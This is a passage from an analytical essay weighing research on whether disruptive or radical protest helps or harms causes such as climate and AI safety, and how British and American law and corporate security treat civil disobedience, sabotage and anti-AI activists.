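Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who hears about which protest. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six for a 2020 paper, on causes that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants identified less with a movement when its protests were harmful to others or highly disruptive. The researchers called this the "activist's dilemma", because the actions that attract the most attention may also drive away potential supporters. The experiments' main weakness is that participants gave their reactions straight after reading about a protest, so the results can't show whether they would still be annoyed a month later.

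More recent studies measure attitudes toward the activists and toward their goals separately. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for climate action. A survey experiment by Joly had a similar result for mass obstruction. A small loss of support could easily go undetected in samples of a few hundred people, so these studies are better evidence against a large backlash than against a small one.

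Tactics may also matter less than how journalists describe them. In *Do Words Matter?*, Testori (2026) found that both tactics and journalists' descriptions were associated with people's opinions of climate activism, and that those opinions were associated with supporting climate action that involved some personal sacrifice. These associations don't show that a more favorable headline would have increased support.

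### The radical flank effect

A group that makes itself unpopular might still help its more moderate allies, or it might harm them too. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who named this the radical flank effect, notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outsiders think its aims and tactics are. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, counts Martin Luther King's organisation, for example, as radical beside the older National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), although many people now remember him as the moderate alternative to Black Power.

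Haines's best-known evidence is a 1984 study of the income of seven large American civil rights organisations from the 1950s to 1970. As Black activism became more radical, white donors gave more money to the moderate organisations. Haines concluded that the expected "white backlash" had not happened, at least among donors. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites the study in defence of Just Stop Oil.

But he studied only one movement and had nothing to compare it with. Donors might have given more because of the moderates' own victories, or because they saw white officials attack peaceful marchers on television. Donors were also a small and unusual part of the public, so their giving could have risen even during a backlash among voters.

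### Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested whether one group's extreme tactics help another group. Two of the three researchers had earlier studied the activist's dilemma. Each participant read about two invented organisations. The first came in four versions, combining moderate or radical demands with moderate or radical tactics. The second was always the same moderate group. This design separated the effect of radical demands from that of radical tactics.

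Their first experiment concerned animal rights and had 1,116 participants, divided equally between Republicans, Democrats and independents. The radical demand was to end all human consumption of animals, and the moderate one was to improve conditions on factory farms. Activists with radical tactics blocked traffic and office entrances, doused meat trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers.

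The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The first activist group wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or over fifteen years. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Participants rated the moderate group slightly higher if they had just read about radical tactics:

| Average rating of the moderate group | After moderate tactics | After radical tactics |
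|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The gain in support was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment. The group that used the radical tactics lost support, which fell from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment.

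Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to a contrast effect. A group that holds marches looks more reasonable beside one that throws stones, which leads people to identify with it more and therefore support it more. Their data fit this explanation, but they measured identification and support at the same stage and manipulated neither, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. The effect did not depend on which political party participants favoured, and support for climate policies did not fall.

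The researchers acknowledge that their design favours a contrast effect, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, people might instead remember vaguely that climate activists throw stones and think worse of both groups. No participants read about the moderate group alone, so the experiments show that a radical ally helps a moderate group more than a second moderate group does, but not that it helps more than having no ally. The radical tactics were also tested in combination, so the results don't show whether blocking a doorway alone would produce the effect.

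Later experiments have been less consistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about two campaigns. In the first, over sustainable food at a British university (485 people), a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, over fracking in the United States (455 people), it only lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics used.

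### A week on the M25

In November 2022 researchers looked for the effect outside the laboratory. Just Stop Oil had told Social Change Lab when it would begin a week of climbing gantries to block the M25, so the polling firm YouGov was able to survey 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the protests began. From 14 November, 1,415 of them answered again. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth.

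*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, Nature Sustainability, 2024) reports that the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. More importantly, the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not increase with awareness, and neither did willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab had reported these results earlier in more detail.

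Surveying the same people twice is better than surveying two different samples, because it removes any fixed differences between the samples. It still doesn't prove that the blockade caused the change. The researchers could not choose who heard about the blockade, and almost everyone in Britain could have, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and COP27, the United Nations climate summit that opened on 6 November. Either could have improved their opinion of an environmental charity.

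Social Change Lab has a good reply to the objection that news from COP27 explains the pattern. If it did, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not. But the reply doesn't address the possibility that the survey, by describing the two groups side by side, created some of the contrast it was meant to detect.

It also doesn't account for people who exaggerate what they know. The researchers included a fictional organisation as a check, and about 60% of respondents said they had heard of it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the survey partly measured who wanted to seem well informed about the environment. Respondents who were keener to seem well informed the second time would have reported both more awareness and more support.

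The effect is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Even if the whole link is causal, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil explains only about a third of the increase in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with a 0.09-point gain in support. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.02, while average support rose by 0.06. A member of the research team nevertheless wrote in the Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth". The wording in the published title, "linked to", is more accurate.

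A German study suggests that any benefit fades. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation changed attitudes towards the school strikers of Fridays for Future. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, after checking its output against human coding.

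When coverage of Last Generation increased over a 30-day period, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, as did comments on left-leaning news sites. Comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. Over longer periods the researchers found no benefit, and the effect on comments on left-leaning sites was negative. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, and something else in the news could have driven both the coverage and the comments.

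Mayrhofer and colleagues also suggest why laboratory studies tend to find more harm than studies of real campaigns do. Participants in an experiment are usually encountering the group for the first time and may be irritated by it. Most people polled about Last Generation or Just Stop Oil have already been hearing about the group for months and may have got used to it.

### Riots, rain and votes

Public opinion matters to politicians partly because it affects votes. In 2020 Omar Wasow, then a political scientist at Princeton, published a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. According to Naked Capitalism's *Why the UK (and US) Left Is Wrong To Be So Dismissive*, he found that nonviolent protests helped the civil rights cause, particularly when the police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Violent protests pushed white voters towards the Republicans. Princeton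 University's *How Violent Protests Change Politics* (2020) quotes Wasow telling an interviewer that peaceful protest had achieved much of what militants wanted "without splintering the Democratic coalition".

Wasow used rainfall as a natural experiment to estimate the effect of violent protests. Rain keeps people indoors, and where it falls doesn't depend on local politics. So if places that were wet in April 1968, when riots followed King's assassination, later voted differently from similar places that were dry, the riots probably caused the difference. He estimated that the riots reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 10 points. His evidence on nonviolent protest is weaker, because he compared similar counties with and without protests, and the counties with protests may already have been moving towards the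 Democrats.

Other research suggests that riots can help a cause. Scientific American's *The Problem with Protesting Violence with Violence* mentions a 2019 study that found local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), in *Violence, What is It Good for?*, argue that repeated waves of riots can wear down a government's resources and its will to refuse concessions. These results could all be correct, since a riot may win concessions from a city that wants it to stop and still frighten voters elsewhere.

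### Bringing down governments

The best-known figures in favour of nonviolence come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Nature cites the Philippine revolution of 1986, which removed Ferdinand Marcos, as a nonviolent success. Chenoweth and Stephan think peaceful campaigns did better mainly because more people could join them, which made some of the regime's supporters more likely to change sides.

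Critics object to how the study classifies its cases. A Films For Action article points out that the "violent" category consists of civil wars, and that the study ignores riots and property destruction. The figures therefore compare mass protest with warfare. A largely peaceful campaign in which some people burned police stations could still count as nonviolent.

The selection of cases is also a problem. Rebels may take up arms because peaceful protest looks hopeless against a particular regime, so the violent campaigns may have faced harder opponents. A peaceful movement that the police crushed when it had fifty members would not have entered the data. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for differences between regimes, but they could only adjust for those they could measure.

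Malm asked what happens when a mostly peaceful movement has a violent fringe. *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2023) reviews the research on this question. Organised armed violence appears to reduce a peaceful movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are more ambiguous. These findings weigh against imitating the African National Congress's armed wing, but they leave Malm's case for sabotage unresolved.

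### How confident should anyone be?

Michael Dickens, a blogger who donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and admits he would like protests to work, tried to quantify the effects of protest in *Do Protests Work?* (2025). He excluded laboratory studies and ordinary correlations and found five natural experiments, most of which relied on rainfall. One was Wasow's study of riots. The other four covered peaceful American protests: the first Earth Day in 1970, the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009, the Women's March of 2017 and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020.

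Rain on other days shouldn't change votes, so a good check on this method is to see whether it seems to. The Tea Party and Earth Day studies passed. The Black Lives Matter study failed because weather also predicted the election result in six of the nine other periods tested, so Dickens left it out of his calculations. Where it had rained on the Tea Party's day of protest, the Republicans' later share of the vote was about 1.5 percentage points lower. Counties where it had rained on Earth Day, 22 April 1970, had more birth defects a decade later, presumably because smaller demonstrations had led to weaker efforts against pollution.

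Dickens concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in at least some contexts. In the discussion under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he applied that figure to peaceful protests, and gave an 80% probability that violent ones don't work and a 40% probability that violence backfires.

One reader was surprised that Dickens was so confident after describing the evidence as thin. Dickens replied that 80 or 90% was enough to act on but wasn't high by scientific standards. He argued that a single perfect study that barely reached statistical significance could move someone from 50% to about 80%, but conceded that he wasn't sure how much to discount for imperfect studies. Another reader doubted that academics had studied the question neutrally. A third thought a movement could keep the public's sympathy if it had a large official wing that disowned the violence. Dickens guessed that an entirely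 peaceful movement would do best, but he knew of no good direct evidence on movements that mixed peaceful and violent tactics.

Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, and this problem is easier to measure. Dickens tested how much it could matter by adding one imaginary study with no effect for each real one. This halved the estimated effect on votes, from 1.59 to 0.80 percentage points, and left it barely significant. A critic had earlier called the conclusions of Social Change Lab's report *Protest movements* overconfident given its methods. Dickens agreed that the group had overstated several individual studies, but he thought its general conclusions were sound.

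The 90% figure seems reasonable for the large, nationwide and mostly lawful protests he studied. It is little use for judging blockades, because none of his natural experiments isolated their effect. The 80% figure is less well supported, because the only natural experiment behind it concerned riots on a scale that no group in the AI, climate or biosecurity movements has approached. Neither figure is a good basis for deciding whether to join a sit-in at the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

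### What carries over to a small movement of experts

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on protests against AI yet, so PauseAI and Stop AI have to extrapolate from other causes. The safest assumption is that people will dislike protesters who disrupt their day, since researchers have found this for causes on both the left and the right.

Assuming that disruption won't hurt the cause is riskier for AI than for climate change. Most Britons had an opinion about climate change long before Just Stop Oil existed, and a roadblock was unlikely to change it. Fewer people have a settled view on whether AI could cause human extinction, so an unpopular group might shape their first impression of the idea. An animal advocate who read Social Change Lab's report said that a minority of activists had poisoned the word "vegan" in the United States. In reply to a similar worry, James Özden, one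 of the researchers, said that disruption over an unfamiliar issue mostly makes undecided people take a side, but he admitted that there isn't good evidence on how many go each way.

In the 2023 polls, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, which is mildly encouraging for the protesters. Another researcher in the same discussion expected radical tactics to be good at forcing an issue onto the agenda but poor at persuading people who disagree. If so, disruption might help a demand for regulation, which is already popular, more than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban. Disruption would help only if people learned what the protesters were demanding, and most people never learned what Just Stop Oil's demand was.

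For a radical flank to help, the public also has to be able to tell it apart from the moderates. Friends of the Earth has been active in Britain since 1971, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI are both a few years old and have similar names, and few people could say how they differ. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are one. Sriram Krishnan grouped them together when he spoke of "the doomers" after the attack on Altman's home. Simpson and colleagues also expect moderates to gain more if they publicly distance themselves from the radicals. On this evidence, PauseAI was sensible to expel people who wanted to break the law and to be open about doing so, whether or not it privately sympathized with them.

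The estimated effects of protest on votes would be small for a small movement. Dickens reports an estimate of about 12.6 extra Republican votes for each Tea Party protester. At that rate, PauseAI's rally of about 1,000 people in November 2026 would have produced fewer than 13,000 extra votes in a country where more than 150 million people vote for president. The Tea Party also had candidates its supporters could vote for, whereas PauseAI's supporters may have no one on the ballot who wants a pause.

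Chenoweth and Stephan's figures apply even less here. The Clamshell Alliance, Just Stop Oil and Stop AI never tried to overthrow a government, so none of them would have qualified for the study. Stop AI's 3.5% target has the same limitation. The idea that insiders can change sides might still carry over. OpenAI's staff reversed a major decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a protest that won over a few hundred engineers could matter more than one that impressed a million voters. But no study has measured whether a blockade makes a company's employees more sympathetic or more defensive.

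Biosecurity specialists and AI policy researchers depend on a still smaller audience of officials, funders and colleagues. Social Change Lab has low confidence that protest changes policymakers' beliefs, because few people have studied it. *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a study of protests by environmental scientists, cites an experiment by Friedman in which people saw a greater risk when a scientist engaged in civil disobedience. But the public's reaction may be a poor guide to what colleagues think. Cyrus Eaton's publicity, for example, did damage inside Pugwash that an opinion poll would not have detected.

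## Do governments and companies treat peaceful lawbreaking differently from sabotage?

English judges have long recognised civil disobedience as a special kind of lawbreaking. In a 2006 case about activists who had broken into military bases to hinder the invasion of Iraq, Lord Hoffmann wrote that civil disobedience had "a long and honourable history in this country". He described an unwritten bargain in which protesters keep a sense of proportion, avoid excessive damage or inconvenience, and accept the penalty. In return, the police and prosecutors show restraint, and judges take the protesters' motives into account in sentencing.

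Rawls and King would have recognised most of this, but Hoffmann's test covers inconvenience as well as damage. A group that blocks a motorway without breaking anything may think it has kept its side of the bargain, and a judge may disagree because of the disruption.

### Britain after the roadblocks

Parliament responded to Extinction Rebellion and its successors with two laws. The first, the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, replaced the old judge-made offence of public nuisance with a statutory one. A person commits it by intentionally or recklessly causing serious harm to the public, which includes serious annoyance or inconvenience. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, the same as for most criminal damage. The Act also raised the maximum penalty for blocking a road from a fine to six months in prison, and let the police restrict marches because of their noise.

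The Public Order Act 2023 targeted particular tactics by creating offences of locking on (attaching oneself to a person, object or building to cause serious disruption), tunnelling, obstructing major transport works and interfering with key national infrastructure. All are in force, according to Liberty's *Protest / Public Order Act*. The UK government lists printing presses as infrastructure alongside airports, railways and oil and gas sites. Extinction Rebellion had blocked newspaper presses in 2020.

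Under the 2023 Act, courts can also issue orders restricting what people with a record of disruptive protest can do in future. Breaking one of these orders without a reasonable excuse carries up to six months in prison, according to TV Edwards' *The right to protest and the Public Order Act 2023*. Sabotage was already a serious crime, so the two laws mainly made the legal consequences of obstruction more severe.

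In July 2024 Judge Christopher Hehir jailed Roger Hallam for five years and four other Just Stop Oil supporters for four years each. They had joined a video call to recruit people to climb the M25 gantries in November 2022, and a jury had convicted them of conspiring to cause a public nuisance. Prosecutors said the protest cost the economy more than £765,000 and the police £1.1 million.

Sixteen Just Stop Oil protesters, including the five planners, appealed against their sentences over four protests in 2022, according to the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025). In March 2025 the judges reduced six sentences and upheld the other ten. The BBC's *JSO co-founder's sentence reduced by appeal court* reported their finding that Hehir had failed to take the planners' conscientious motives into account. Greenpeace UK, which intervened in the case, lists the planners' new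 sentences as four years for Hallam, three each for Louise Lancaster and Daniel Shaw, and two and a half each for Cressida Gethin and Lucia Whittaker De Abreu.

The two supporters who sprayed the Radcliffe Camera, an Oxford library building, got much lighter sentences in September 2026. A jury convicted Daniel Knorr, and Noah Crane pleaded guilty. According to Just Stop Oil, both also had to do unpaid work, and Knorr had to pay £4,000 in costs and Crane £1,500.

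| Protest | Damage or disruption | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the M25 protest | Four days of motorway disruption, no property damage alleged | 4 to 5 years, cut to 2.5 to 4 years |
| Soup on the Van Gogh | About £10,000 of damage to the frame | 20 months and 2 years, upheld on appeal |
| Paint on the Radcliffe Camera | £2,985 for cleaning | 16 and 20 weeks, suspended |

The planners of the motorway blockade received years in prison, while Knorr and Crane were not jailed for spraying a historic building. The number of people affected, the defendant's record and the choice of judge all seem to matter more than whether anyone damaged property. The blockade affected hundreds of thousands of drivers, and the soup-throwers, whom Hehir also sentenced, went to prison for damage not much worse than Knorr and Crane's.

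However, British law does single out sabotage in extreme cases. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, serious damage to property can be terrorism if it is meant to influence the government for a political cause. In July 2025 ministers used the Act to ban Palestine Action, which targets companies that supply arms to Israel, after members damaged two military aircraft. The ban also criminalised peaceful support for the group, and police then arrested more than 2,000 people, many of them for sitting quietly with placards supporting it. The High Court ruled against the ban in February 2026, but that October Holdo wrote that expressing support for the group was still a crime.

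### "Eco-terrorism" and Operation Backfire

American officials described environmental sabotage as terrorism much earlier. Ron Arnold, a campaigner against environmental regulation, popularised the word "eco-terrorism" in a 1983 magazine article. He later defined it as crime committed to save nature, which would include a sit-in. The FBI's definition, which an official gave to Congress in 2002, required violence or the threat of it, including against property, so it covered fires in empty buildings but not sit-ins.

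In 2005 another FBI official told a Senate committee that environmental and animal rights extremists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Their attacks in the United States had killed no one, while ten years earlier a bomber hostile to the federal government had killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. The official could point to more than a thousand incidents and over $100 million in damage, so the movement was a serious criminal problem, but ranking it first gave a great deal of weight to property damage.

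By then the FBI had combined several arson investigations under the name Operation Backfire. A former member of an Earth Liberation Front cell agreed to record his old friends, and the arrests began in December 2005. Prosecutors linked the group to about twenty attacks between 1996 and 2001, including the fires at Vail and the University of Washington. Ten defendants in Oregon pleaded guilty, and in 2007 Judge Ann Aiken sentenced them to about three to thirteen years.

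Prosecutors asked for the terrorism enhancement, the same rule that a judge later applied to Jessica Reznicek. Judge Aiken considered each fire separately and applied the enhancement only where the evidence showed that the arsonists meant to influence or retaliate against the government. She didn't apply it to a defendant who had helped burn down a privately owned slaughterhouse. This test has little to do with how dangerous a fire is, since a fire at a slaughterhouse can kill a firefighter just as one at a ranger station can.

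American courts have sometimes defined sabotage more narrowly, as when judges reversed the Y-12 activists' sabotage convictions. But judges can correct the label only in cases that reach court, and officials and companies can keep using it elsewhere.

### Pipelines and Greenpeace

Thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota in 2016 and early 2017 to oppose the Dakota Access pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux feared would pollute their water. Most were peaceful, though some obstructed construction or damaged equipment. TigerSwan, a security firm working for the pipeline's builder, Energy Transfer, described the movement in internal reports as an "ideologically driven insurgency" and compared the protesters to jihadist fighters.

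State legislators soon began passing laws to protect "critical infrastructure". Oklahoma's 2017 law grades offences by what the trespasser intends and does. Simple trespass is a misdemeanour. Trespassing with intent to damage a site or impede its operations is a felony punishable by up to a year in prison, and causing damage can bring ten years. An organisation that conspires with the offender can be fined ten times as much as the individual, up to $1 million.

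Oklahoma's law treats damage as worse than obstruction, but it puts someone who plans a peaceful blockade in the same category as someone who enters a site intending to break a machine. The tenfold fine also gives groups a reason to avoid anyone who might break the law, even if they could have kept that person peaceful. A conservative policy network turned the law into a model bill, and about twenty states have since adopted similar laws. Police in Louisiana used that state's version against opponents of another Energy Transfer pipeline, but the local prosecutor dropped the charges in 2021.

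Energy Transfer also sued three Greenpeace organisations, accusing them of training and supplying people who obstructed the Dakota Access pipeline, and of spreading false claims that damaged the company's relations with banks. Greenpeace replied that it had played a small part in a protest led by Native Americans. Greenpeace International said it had only signed an open letter with hundreds of other groups. The Greenpeace organisations called the case an attempt to silence critics through legal costs.

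In March 2025 a North Dakota jury found all three liable for defamation, trespass, conspiracy and other wrongs, and awarded more than $660 million. The company presented the verdict as a victory for people who know the difference between free speech and breaking the law. In October the judge cut the award to about $345 million, partly because some of the damages overlapped, and he confirmed the lower sum in early 2026. Greenpeace said it would seek a new trial and, if necessary, appeal to the state's supreme court.

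The reduced award is still more than a hundred times the restitution that Reznicek and Ruby Montoya owe for damaging the same pipeline. The two sums are for different conduct, since much of Greenpeace's liability was for what it said. But the comparison shows why a nonviolent organisation with money may have more to fear from a lawsuit than two saboteurs with no assets.

### Monitoring opponents of AI

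So far, American courts have distinguished sharply between peaceful and violent opponents of AI, while intelligence analysts have distinguished between them less carefully. San Francisco police ticketed the four people who blocked Anthropic's doors in November 2026, and Wynd Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, while Daniel Moreno-Gama faces a charge of attempted murder.

In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which is in Philadelphia's police department and shares information with other agencies, circulated a confidential bulletin about threats to data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) published its contents. The centre's analysts thought violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres, but admitted they had no specific information about local plans. Their examples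 included someone online who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to a war against machines in the novel *Dune*.

The analysts also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so they were treating lawful protest as a possible warning of sabotage. Four months later, shots were fired at an Indianapolis councillor's house, so the fear of violence had some basis. But disruptive protest is a useful warning only if protesters are unusually likely to become violent, and the bulletin's examples don't establish that.

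Many opponents of data centres have no history of activism. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 related arrests in the United States in the first seven months of the year. One of those arrested was Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager in Indiana, who had refused to identify himself before speaking at a public meeting.

Private firms sell similar warnings. Boguslaw (2026) obtained the intelligence company RANE's offer to assess "anti-technology sector sentiment" for the federal agency that regulates energy transmission. Another firm, Liferaft, searched thousands of posts and warned that anger was moving "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric". Ordinary political campaigns also begin that way, but a company that sells threat reports has an obvious interest in the more alarming interpretation. Almost the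 reverse of Liferaft, PauseAI thinks isolated people are more dangerous than organised ones.

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists. He cited a podcast in which Keon Ellison, who manages the company's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a large city. The risk-detection firm Samdesk told Anthropic about an hour in advance that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time, and security staff took the executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Boguslaw also found a job advertisement for an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats, including activism alongside terrorism and crime.

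Anthropic did not respond to the magazine, but in July it had told The Wall Street Journal that its security staff monitor people whose conduct worries them, which helps the company notice escalation early. It had also reported a man to the police for telling its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights", but it refused to show them his messages, citing its own policy. The man later said he had been joking, and he was never charged.

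Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that nothing in the podcast shows Anthropic investigating individual protesters or using Claude to watch them. Holdo nevertheless wrote that the company had begun "registering anti-AI protesters". Steering an executive around a demonstration is ordinary security work, and Anthropic had reason to be nervous. Five days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed", according to records described in The Currency.

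The job advertisement is more troubling because it doesn't say which kinds of activism the analyst should investigate. A company also has a motive to report too many people. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, said AI companies risk serious liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. They have much less to lose when they report someone harmless.

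### Does harsh treatment keep protest peaceful?

Supporters of tough laws expect them to deter disruption. Critics expect some activists to decide they might as well commit sabotage if peaceful protest is punished the same way.

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria made the critics' argument in 1764, when he warned that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same penalty, people have no reason to avoid the worse one. The problem is greater when the milder crime is committed openly. Suppose someone who blocks a road and waits for the police is certain to get three years, while a secret saboteur would get eight years but has only a 10% chance of being caught. The saboteur's expected sentence is less than ten months. Doubling both penalties would add three years to the protester's expected sentence and less than ten months to the saboteur's.

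Some evidence suggests that punishment deters activists. Extinction Rebellion complained about new laws when it gave up disruption, and Just Stop Oil stopped when many of its members were in prison or awaiting trial. But Extinction Rebellion made its decision before the 2023 Act and the longest sentences, and both groups had other reasons. Just Stop Oil also came back, though with only about 60 people. Crane, one of the two Oxford defendants, said after sentencing that he expected to offend again within two years. He may have been showing off, but Stephen Kelly's decades of Plowshares arrests suggest that some activists are not deterred.

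The Earth Liberation Front never recovered after Operation Backfire, which makes the operation look like a clearer success. But the prosecutions can't explain why the cell stopped, because it had broken up several years before the arrests. They may have discouraged imitators. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so good detective work would probably deter more than heavier penalties for people who wait to be arrested.

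The best historical evidence for a backlash comes from South Africa. The government banned the African National Congress in 1960, after decades of mostly peaceful campaigning, and its leaders formed an armed wing the next year. Nelson Mandela said at his trial that the state had left them no other way to resist. The Spies for Peace in Britain were a much milder case, but they too chose secrecy after the government jailed the people who had announced their plans for Wethersfield. More recently, Shut the System, a British group that damages the property of banks and insurers, has cited the crackdown on open protest as one reason it works in secret.

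Activists have an interest in blaming the state for their own choices, so statistical studies are a useful check on their accounts. In 2009 the criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland. They found more evidence that the measures provoked violence than that they deterred it. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a significant fall in the risk of attacks. But the republicans were already armed, so the study can't show what a peaceful climate group would do after a long prison sentence.

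Both predictions could be right about different people. Most supporters of a peaceful movement have moral objections to sabotage, or have jobs and children, and will probably stop protesting or join a lawful march if the penalties rise. A few may turn to sabotage in secret. Roadblocks would fall in either case, so a government that counts only roadblocks would conclude that the penalties had worked. No one seems to have followed a group of activists for long enough to find out how many respond in each way.

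Deterring a movement's peaceful majority can also make its members less willing to report someone they notice becoming dangerous. Stop AI told the police and the AI companies about its co-founder Sam Kirchner. Its members would have had more reason to hesitate if they had expected the report to put the rest of them on a watchlist.
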